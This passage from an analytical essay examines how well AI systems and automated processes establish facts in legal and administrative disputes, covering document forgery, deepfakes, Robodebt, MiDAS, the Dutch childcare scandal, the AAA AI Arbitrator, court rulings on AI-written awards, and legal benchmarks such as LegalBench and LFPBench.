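The tenant might also change the date on the removal firm's receipt. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested whether experienced reviewers would notice such forgeries. They had AI agents replace the names, addresses and account or tax numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, which produced 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three people who had worked in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files, without knowing the files were forged.

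Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) mentioned a real sign of forgery. In all 14, the reviewer had noticed account or tax numbers that did not match. Some reviewers also thought backgrounds or transactions looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. The table shows how often reviewers noticed a real sign, depending on what there was to find.

| Mismatched numbers | Judgements | Noticed a real sign |
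|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

A model that compared every number across an applicant's files could probably do much better on the first two rows. It would have nothing to compare in the third row, where only the bank or employer could expose the forgery. Software that looks for visual traces can also miss forgeries. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) notes that one type of detector finds visual edits well but misses changes in meaning.

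The 10.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often professionals catch forgeries, because the study used only three reviewers, paid them little and included no genuine files for comparison. The study also comes from a company that sells forgery detection.

Recordings raise the same problem. OpenAI and Meta have warned US courts about deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), though there are few reported cases so far, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Recordings can also be fabricated without AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on an informant's fabricated recordings. Nobody has established that AI produced them, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

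People can also claim that genuine recordings are fake. The Canadian Judicial Council calls this the "liar's dividend" in guidance summarised by Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The Council advises judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them merely because deepfake technology exists nor rejecting them without consideration.

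*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a similar approach by the Iowa Supreme Court in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her as she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence talked about deepfakes in general and offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, so the court held that the jury had been entitled to see it. A model that examined only the video file would have missed the woman's recognition of these details, which connected the video to real events.

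### Which safeguards survive when a model reads a file

Courts do not expect the parties to be neutral, so they rely on procedures that make deception harder and give the other side a chance to expose it.

In cross-examination, a party questions the other side's witness. The questioner knows the dispute and has a reason to look for weaknesses in the testimony. If the landlord asks how the neighbour knows the date, the answer may reveal that the neighbour is only repeating what the tenant said. Cross-examination can be useful because it produces new information like this, even though demeanour is a poor guide to honesty. But an aggressive lawyer can also confuse an honest witness.

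A model that reads a transcript can draw on any questioning by the lawyers, but in most benefits, insurance and platform disputes nobody has questioned the witnesses. The model could send its own questions, but a neighbour giving evidence for a tenant would have time to consult the tenant or a chatbot before replying in writing. Running a live hearing takes other skills, such as keeping cross-examination within the rules, which was one of the model judge's weak points in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025).

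Disclosure duties make it harder for parties to submit only the evidence that favours them. In a US federal civil case, each party can demand relevant documents from the other, including damaging ones. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable. When a model decides the case, these duties still help if they apply before anyone assembles the file. Otherwise the model receives only what each side chose to send. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the evidence. Xu found that models often listed evidence on both sides of a claim and then gave a one-sided verdict.

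Penalties for perjury, which is lying under oath, discourage deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. An organisation can keep a similar deterrent by requiring signed declarations and warning that false ones have consequences. But the warning deters people only if they think someone might check. An office that automates its decisions and stops telephoning witnesses will catch fewer liars, and regular claimants and their advisers may notice.

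The right to see and answer the other side's evidence is the easiest safeguard to keep, because the organisation only has to send each party the other's documents and wait for a reply before the model decides. If the tenant has altered the removal firm's receipt, the landlord has a good reason to call the firm to check it.

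## Automated and delegated decisions in practice

Governments delegated decisions to computers long before language models existed, and some of the results led to official inquiries. Three of the best-documented failures involve benefits. In Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, most of the damage came from how the authorities established the facts. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a harsh reading of the rule caused much of the damage.

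These older, simpler systems used data matching, fixed rules and basic risk scores. They show how an organisation can delegate badly, but not how accurately a current model would decide the same cases.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The tax office, however, usually had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. The scheme worked like this:

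1. A computer compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had reported to the welfare agency.
2. If the employer's total was higher, the agency asked the person to confirm or correct the figures.
3. If the person did not reply, or could not supply details for each fortnight, the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from these averages, and the agency demanded the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

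Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. If the employer's record covers the full year, averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The system would calculate that the person was entitled to A$100 a fortnight and had been overpaid A$450 each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

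The arithmetic and the benefit rule in this example are both correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the agency had. Anyone who checked only the calculation would have missed the false income figures, as expected from the fourth premise.

Before Robodebt, agency staff often asked employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency left this to recipients, some of whom had to account for jobs they had left years before. This in effect moved the burden of proof onto them. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several 2017 cases that the agency had to prove a debt, and that a recipient's failure to disprove it was not enough. The agency did not appeal and kept using the method.

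In 2019, Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court to challenge a debt of about A$2,750. When the agency finally obtained her actual pay records, it calculated that she owed A$1.48. The government conceded that the original demand had been unlawful. In 2021, Judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

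Robodebt supports the argument about facts, but its false findings came from a legal mistake about how to find facts, as many did in the UK asylum refusals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Because the same mistake affected everyone, one successful challenge was enough to defeat the whole method.

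### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Unlike Robodebt, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was used to accuse people of fraud. An unemployment claimant commits fraud only by deliberately misleading the agency, so the agency has to establish the claimant's intent as well as their earnings.

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could find that a claimant had committed fraud without any human involvement. It compared claims with employers' records, and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, which made people appear to have worked while they were claiming benefits. When the figures did not match, it sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had deliberately given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If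 no answer came, MiDAS could record fraud automatically.

Silence is very weak evidence of dishonesty when people may not have seen the question. If 80% of dishonest claimants and 70% of honest ones failed to reply (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 0.80 / 0.70, or about 1.14. Silence would then raise a 10% chance of fraud to only about 11%. The agency nevertheless demanded repayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

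A state review of 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. The completed review covered 40,195 such findings and concluded that 85% were wrong. Some of the claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

The state also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not measure how many errors they prevented. But the error rate shows that involving a person does not guarantee accurate findings, particularly if that person starts from the computer's accusation.

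Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents could claim a benefit that covered part of their childcare costs, and had to pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority treated parents who paid less than their full share as entitled to nothing. If a parent received €10,000 over a year but paid only €2,800 of the remaining €3,000 owed to the childcare provider, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. Missing paperwork could have the same result.

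The parent and the authority might agree on every payment and date in such a case. They disagree about what the rule requires, so better evidence would not have helped the parent, and the harm would fall under applying the rule in the error formula.

The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it decided that the authority could reduce the demand to reflect what a parent had actually paid. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

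A more accurate model might have made matters worse. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models told to follow the law mostly disregarded fairness. If the authority had given such a model the authority's strict reading of the law, the model would probably have applied it to every parent, including those a sympathetic official might have spared.

The authority also made serious mistakes about facts. It stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency, without establishing what each parent had done. It also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

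The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Many families' claims for further losses have taken years.

The three affairs became famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show what share of automated decisions fail at each step. They do show that errors at either step can ruin many people. A language model could avoid some of the old mistakes, for instance by reading a payslip or a letter explaining that a job ended in December. But it will repeat the worst feature of Robodebt and MiDAS if an office tells it to treat silence as agreement.

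### An AI arbitrator for cases without witnesses

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker, whose decision, called an award, is normally binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations, has given an AI system much of the work but limited the disputes it can handle.

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator to users in November 2025. The launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the system to construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and submit only documents. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) explains that this excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility. Developers trained the system on earlier construction awards. Law360 (2025) reports that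 there were about 1,400, all from cases that arbitrators had decided on documents alone.

Despite its name, the AI Arbitrator does not issue awards. The table follows the process described on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

| Step | Who does it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | AI | The parties |
| Write a case summary and timeline | AI | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
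| Identify the key issues | AI | The arbitrator |
| Analyse those issues | AI | The arbitrator |
| Draft an award | AI | The arbitrator |
| Issue the award | The arbitrator | A court, on limited grounds |

The parties' check is useful because a decision-maker who misreads a claim will probably decide it badly. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the system summarises both sides correctly but accepts the wrong side's account, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is issued.

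Such disagreements can easily arise even when nobody gives evidence in person. Suppose a roofer will lose a bonus unless the roof was finished by 1 March. The roofer recorded in the site diary that the work ended on 27 February, but the owner complained in an email dated 4 March that workers were still on the roof. Someone has to decide which document to believe, or whether the workers were only clearing up. Like testimony from the roofer, the diary entry is a statement by someone with a stake in the answer.

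This is harder to settle without a hearing. At a hearing, the owner could ask when the roofer wrote the diary entry and who else was there that day. An arbitrator who sees only the documents may be unable to tell whether the roofer wrote it a month later.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has tried to keep out the harder disputes of this kind. Its October 2025 question-and-answer page, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, describes suitable cases as ones "without live witnesses or complex factual issues". The page also lists analysing evidence among the system's tasks. A simple factual issue can still be contested, and it can decide the whole case, as it does in the roofer's dispute.

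Much then depends on how independently the arbitrator reviews the draft. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and thinks arbitrators could end up reviewing the machine's output instead of judging the case independently. An arbitrator who reads the roofer's diary and the owner's email before opening the draft would be better protected against this bias than one who starts with the draft and looks for mistakes.

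Few cases have tested any of this. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes as well, but still only for two-party cases decided on documents alone.

The AAA advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and cost savings of 35% to 45%, but these figures don't measure whether the awards are right. It published the same time saving, and a cost saving of at least 35%, before the launch, based on early testing.

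In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to predict a decision from one party's submissions. It could help people with weak cases settle. It might also let a party rehearse its evidence before the real case, as a claimant could with a publicly available model.

### A Quebec award built on cases that do not exist

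An arbitrator can also delegate too much of a decision without telling the parties. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care home that claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The governing agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but notice of the dispute did not come until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

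The care home and its association argued that the deadline was invalid and that Jeanniot had relied on AI to write the award. The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected the first argument. A Quebec court cannot set aside an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and an appeals court had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract.

The second argument succeeded. Jeanniot had cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that did not exist. These were the only cases and scholarship in his own award, apart from the sources in his summaries of the parties' positions. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award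 for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning.

The false citations are strong evidence that Jeanniot did not check his sources. They are weaker evidence that AI made the decision, because an arbitrator could decide that a claim was late and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. People sometimes discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, and Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had looked for real cases.

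Sheehan objected to delegating any part of the decision to AI, and did not distinguish findings of fact from legal reasoning. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, translators and AI tools, and an award with a false citation on a minor point might survive a challenge.

The case nevertheless shows why courts may catch over-reliance on AI more often on questions of law than in findings of fact. Anyone can look up a case number and find that it doesn't match the case cited. Had Jeanniot let a chatbot decide whether a letter arrived on time, the award might have cited two real exhibits and preferred the wrong one. A summary of Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases, and over-reliance in findings of fact may leave no such signs.

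### *FJL v TGO* and India's stricter rule

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, arose from a divorce. The father had agreed to pay for private schools but stopped paying the fees, then asked a court to move the two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge ruled that the children should stay where they were, and later ordered that this ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal. The parties agreed that the later judgment contained 11 errors in its citations and quotations. One of the cases it cited, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist.

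Three judges upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. She said she would send her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so it could investigate.

Opperman wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. In her view, AI may summarise, research and help with drafting, but it may not be the decision-maker. Like Sheehan, she did not distinguish between facts and law.

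She then applied genuine law to the evidence on file and reached the same result as the acting judge. She could do this because the important facts were on paper and mostly undisputed. For instance, the father's business-class flights for a five-day trip with the children cost nearly four times the maintenance arrears claimed from him a month earlier. If the acting judge had let AI decide which of two witnesses to believe, correcting the list of cases would not have solved the problem, and someone might have had to hear the witnesses again.

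Opperman also quoted a much stricter ruling, which the Supreme Court of India had given four weeks earlier in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*. That ruling requires courts to set aside a decision if even "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" entered the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. Sheehan, by contrast, would consider how serious the breach was and how much it mattered.

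But the Indian judges said that their ruling concerned fake material presented or relied on as precedent, so it does not directly cover a chatbot's false statement that a witness admitted something. Such a statement could do more harm than an invented case, particularly if the invented case was cited for a correct legal point.

### Guidance for judges

Official guidance also focuses on who makes the decision. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which Sheehan quoted, make judges solely responsible for their decisions and forbid them to delegate decision-making to assistants or computer programs. This prohibition covers both findings of fact and rulings on law.

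In England and Wales, judicial guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name, warns that AI output may be inaccurate, and tells them to keep confidential information out of public AI systems. The 2025 guidance also lists specific tasks, describing summarising long texts as potentially useful and advising against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. The list has no entry for weighing evidence, although a judge's personal responsibility would cover that too.

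The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if courts use them for "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or for applying the law to a particular set of facts. Both uses carry the same obligations, so the Act does not require anyone to measure them separately.

Permission to summarise matters more for fact-finding than it may seem. The judge and the lawyers on both sides can compare a summary of a precedent with the published case. Fewer people read a summary of a witness's evidence, and it must leave things out. In the keys case, a summary might record that the neighbour remembers the tenant returning the keys on 30 May but omit the neighbour's remark that the tenant had told them the date. The judge would then count the tenant's story twice, even though every sentence in the summary was true and the judge made the decision personally.

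## Benchmarks that supply the facts, and what changes without them

An office that wants a model to decide disputes, or to summarise them for a judge, will probably compare models by their scores on legal benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with answer keys. The best-known ones give the model the facts and test whether it can work out what follows from them. In the keys case, the model would read that the tenant returned the keys on 2 June and have to answer whether the tenant owes June's rent.

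### What the questions contain

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 short tasks assembled with the help of lawyers. In one, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of US commercial laws, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law, which judges have developed case by case, governs contracts for services and land. It then reads that Alice has agreed to sell Bob her bike for $50 and has to decide which law governs the contract. The correct answer is the Code. The prompt supplies both the rule and the facts, and nobody disputes that Alice agreed to sell the bike.

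Nearly three quarters of the tasks test whether a model can interpret contracts and other legal texts. Only one comes from the law of evidence. In that task, the model must decide whether a statement is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its content is true, but not whether to believe it. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that facts can be "unclear or contested", but they covered only questions with unambiguous answers.

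Another large group of benchmarks tests legal judgment prediction, which means predicting a court's decision from a text about the case. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built the largest early collection, *CAIL2018*, from about 2.7 million Chinese criminal judgments. They used each judgment's description of the facts as the question and took the answers (the relevant law articles, the charge and the prison term) from the same judgment.

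A simple neural network predicted the charge correctly 97.6% of the time. That figure overstates how well it predicts rarer charges, because ten common charges cover 79% of the cases. When Xiao and colleagues gave every charge equal weight, the network identified on average only 21.4% of the cases in which a given charge applied.

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) includes two tasks based on about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In both, the model reads factual paragraphs from the court's description of a case. In one task it must name the articles of the Convention that the state violated, and in the other, the articles the state allegedly violated.

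Newer benchmarks still supply the facts. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *AnnoCaseLaw*, collected 471 US negligence cases, almost all of them appeals, and had law students mark the facts, the precedents and the court's reasoning in each. They chose appeals because the facts are already established by that stage. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) checks whether a model's reasoning covers the right legal issues, as well as whether it predicts the right result, but the task is still to predict a court's order from the facts and claims.

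| Benchmark | What the model receives | Who wrote the facts | What it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, rule-application tasks | A rule and a few facts | Whoever wrote the question | How the rule applies |
| CAIL2018 | The facts section of a criminal judgment | The court that decided the case | Law articles, charge and prison term |
| LexGLUE, human rights tasks | Factual paragraphs from the case description | The court that decided the case | Articles violated, or allegedly violated |
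| AnnoCaseLaw, judgment prediction | Facts and procedural history, with precedents or legal reasoning in some versions | The court that decided the case | Whether the court affirmed, reversed or did some of each |

Fixing the facts is a sound way to test rule application on its own, as in the war crimes experiment in *Judge AI*. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can decide a whole case, including a dispute about what happened.

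### How a judgment's facts can reveal the result

A benchmark that takes its facts from a judgment may not measure rule application well either, because the court had already decided who should win when it wrote them. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) describes how each side first gives an account and revises it in reply to the other. Witnesses may say something new at the hearing. The court then resolves the disputes and records the facts that matter under the rules it has chosen to apply.

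Suppose the judge in the keys case disbelieves the neighbour. The judge might write only that the tenant returned the keys on 2 June, so the fact-finding is already done. Or the judge might describe at length the poor light and the neighbour's distance from the door. A model trained on thousands of judgments could then predict from those details that the tenant lost, without using any knowledge of leases. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the answer has got into the question.

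Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data that would have been available before the decision, and seven of those used text. Three others might have used such data, but their datasets were private. Most of the rest relied on the facts sections of finished judgments, and some also used the court's reasoning. This helps explain why some papers reported accuracy as high as 99%.

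An experiment on European human rights cases suggests how much the source of the facts can affect a model's performance. Medvedeva and others compared models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The best model scored 0.92 on facts from final judgments, but 0.64 on facts the court had published soon after receiving the application.

Leakage probably explains only part of that gap. The earlier summaries rest on what the applicant told the court, so they may leave out the government's best evidence, and even an excellent judge would do worse without it. The comparison shows that scores on finished judgments are a poor guide to performance on pending cases, but not how many of the extra errors came from believing the wrong person.

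Other studies that used suitable text also reported modest results. Only one exceeded 70% accuracy, reaching 75% on human rights cases, and a later study with similar data reached 65% to 68%. Medvedeva and McBride focus mainly on lawyers who want to forecast a result, and they oppose using such systems to judge cases. But they point out that anyone who built a system for judges would have to test it on the material available to a judge before the decision.

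A benchmark can use documents written before the decision and still not test fact-finding. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) gave models the complaints from about 10,800 US class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a large group. Their Longformer model correctly predicted whether the plaintiffs would win in about 63% of cases, while human experts managed 53% on a sample. But "winning" nearly always meant a settlement, and "losing" usually meant an unopposed dismissal. Together with dismissals at the defendant's request, these outcomes made up about 98% of the cases, so very few of the answers depended on a court deciding whose evidence to believe.

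### Starting from the evidence

Courts publish millions of judgments but much less of the evidence behind them. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) therefore recovered the evidence from the judgments themselves. Their benchmark, LFPBench, contains 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, including disputes over leases, wages, inheritance and injuries. They began with 1,000 judgments, and legal experts removed those that described the evidence too vaguely.

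One of the cases closely resembles the keys dispute. A landlord sued a restaurant tenant for 142,082 yuan in rent, fees and penalties, claiming that the tenant had still not moved out by 7 July 2023. The tenant submitted an application to close the restaurant and a chat with one of the landlord's managers as proof that it had left on 31 May. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June. It awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan.

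Liu and colleagues asked models to predict whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. The models worked from three kinds of material:

- **Evidence only:** the claims and a list of each side's evidence.
- **Predicted facts:** the same material, plus findings of fact that the model had first written itself.
- **Court-found facts:** the claims and the facts from the judgment, without the list of evidence.

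The table shows the accuracy of the four general-purpose models. The last two columns show how many percentage points the court's facts added, compared with evidence alone.

| Model | Evidence only | Predicted facts | Court-found facts | Gain where the defendant gave evidence | Gain where the defendant gave none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67% | 51.47% | 55.77% | +1.11 | +11.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80% | 52.58% | 56.44% | +4.85 | +6.86 |
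| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09% | 48.10% | 49.45% | +2.53 | +7.17 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31% | 40.49% | 40.18% | +0.81 | −1.56 |

Three of the four models did better when given the court's facts, as the argument about fact-finding predicts. Having the models write their own findings first recovered 38.5% of the average gain, but only about a sixth for GPT-4o. Two smaller models with extra legal training did so badly that their results are hard to interpret.

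But most of the errors remained when the models no longer had to find the facts. GPT-4o got about 49% of the claims wrong when given the evidence and 44% wrong when given the court's facts, so the correct facts removed only about a tenth of its errors. This comparison is a rough version of a substitution test, which runs the same cases with a model's own findings and then with reference facts. Taken at face value, it suggests that most of GPT-4o's errors had little to do with finding facts.

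The court's findings also helped little when both sides had given evidence, which is where they should help most if conflicting evidence is the main difficulty. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy in those cases only from 50.91% to 52.02%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the defendant gave no evidence, its accuracy rose from 50.31% to 61.53%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

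In an earlier simulation of Chinese civil trials by Chen and colleagues, removing the court's facts also lowered scores only modestly. Both results are somewhat at odds with the claim that most of the risk lies in fact-finding.

### Why the court's facts may have helped so little

One possible explanation is that the models were not given the law. The prompts that Liu and colleagues published contain the type of case, the parties, the claims and either evidence or facts, but no statutes, so a model could fail because it failed to recall a provision of Chinese law. The argument's second premise is about applying clear rules to given facts, so a fair test of it would supply the rule, as LegalBench does.

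The scoring was also strict. A claim counted as "partially supported" if the court awarded slightly less than the full amount or only a small part of it. In the restaurant case, a model could find the correct moving date, apply the lease correctly and still lose a mark by predicting that the court would award the full amount. The landlord's second claim was for legal costs, which the court divided between the parties, so the correct answer there was also "partially supported".

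A program that always answered "fully supported" would have been right 38.7% of the time. GPT-4o's scores of 50.67% and 55.77% were 12 and 17 points better. Measured against that baseline, the court's facts look more useful, although much of the task remained unsolved.

The prompts for deciding claims also told the models to output only a list of numbers, so they could not work through the rules or the sums first. The version with predicted facts let them write something before deciding, which may account for some of its advantage. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 2024 models, and newer models apply rules much more reliably in the experiments on settled facts. If a current model made fewer legal mistakes on LFPBench, a larger share of its errors might come from how it judged the evidence.

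The published prompt for the version with the court's facts instructed models to consult a list of evidence that it did not include, and described the facts as coming from "the model" rather than the court. These problems might have made the models rely less on the facts. Removing the evidence could also have deprived the models of useful information, particularly where both sides had produced documents about the amount owed, which would help explain why the gain was so small in those cases.

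Where the defendant gave no evidence, the list contained little more than the plaintiff's documents and descriptions of what the plaintiff thought they proved. The court's findings could then show where the plaintiff's proof fell short. If so, the 11-point gain does reflect a fact-finding problem, the tendency to accept a one-sided file.

Further results support this explanation. When GPT-4o worked from its own predicted facts and the defendant gave no evidence, it decided 88% of the claims correctly in cases where the plaintiff won everything, but only 30% where the plaintiff lost everything. When the defendant did give evidence, it decided 31% correctly where the plaintiff won everything and 72% where the plaintiff lost everything. GPT-4o seems to have given too much weight to whether the defendant produced evidence and too little to what that evidence showed.

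The order of the evidence also mattered. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff 1.8% of the time when the defendant's evidence came first, and 18.4% when it came last. The true figure was 17.2%. Accuracy was 39.8% with the defendant's evidence first and 49.6% with it last. This difference was bigger than the one the court's facts had made in such cases. Models also tended to predict too many complete wins as the plaintiff's evidence increasingly outnumbered the defendant's.

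Finally, the evidence came from the judgments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that courts summarise evidence and leave out details, which could make the facts harder to find than from the original file. But a court may also describe evidence in a way that suits its conclusion, which would make finding the facts easier. The measured gap between evidence and court-found facts could therefore be too large or too small.

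Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the models' findings resembled the court's, using software that compares the meaning of texts. Predictions were more accurate when the findings were more similar. But overall similarity is a poor check on a finding when a case depends on one date, because such software would probably rate two accounts of a tenancy as nearly identical even if one had the date as 30 May and the other as 2 June.

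These problems make LFPBench weak evidence against the argument, but none of them shows that fact-finding was the main source of error, so the benchmark doesn't support the argument either.

### Finding the passage that matters

Fact-finding includes locating the relevant evidence in a large file. Benchmarks can make this easier by giving the model exactly the passage it needs. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* with a new benchmark, JSFactCheckBench.

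Niwa and colleagues took language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved sources. They excluded two fact-checking sites, whose articles might state the verdict.

Models then had to label 1,738 of the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They received either no evidence, the passage the annotators had quoted, a longer stretch of the same page, or extracts from up to ten pages. The extracts always included the quoted passage if there was one, so the models only had to find it.

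The table shows results when models were given the claim without its surrounding context. Each score is the average F1 score across the three labels.

| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | Longer page | Several pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
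| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

All six models scored within 0.08 of one another when given the quoted passage, but the gap between the best and worst was about three times as large when they were given several pages. A buyer who saw only the second column might choose LLM-jp-4 over Claude Sonnet 5, since their scores there are almost equal, and then find that LLM-jp-4 did much worse on a real file.

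The two commercial models lost some accuracy when they had to read more of a page, but almost none when they had to choose among pages. This is encouraging for offices with long files, but neither model scored above 0.78 in any version of the test, even when given the right passage.

Niwa and colleagues also gave models three levels of context: the claim alone; the claim and the date the evidence was collected; and the claim, the date, the original question and the full answer. Combining these with the four kinds of evidence produced 12 versions of the test. Adding the date had only a small effect, which differed between models.

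The full answer hurt the four smaller models much more. Given alongside the quoted passage, it cut LLM-jp-4's score from 0.741 to 0.370 and raised the share of claims the model called supported from 54% to 93%. LLM-jp-4 seems to have treated the answer containing a claim as evidence for the claim, despite instructions not to. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.776 to 0.714 and Claude Sonnet 5 only from 0.761 to 0.750. A weak model that read the tenant's whole statement might similarly accept the date because the rest of the story supported it.

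Average scores can hide errors on the facts that matter most. With the longer page, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 77% of the supplementary claims but only 67% of the claims that directly answered the original question. If an evaluation of the keys case gave equal marks for the address, the rent and the date of return, a model could score two out of three and still get the case wrong.

These results cover only part of what a court does. The annotators checked public facts against government sites, newspapers and other approved sources. A court deciding when a tenant returned the keys can't look up the date on a government site, and both the tenant and the landlord have an interest in the answer. Choosing the most relevant page is also easier than deciding which of two equally relevant witnesses to believe.

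### Knowing what the evidence is for

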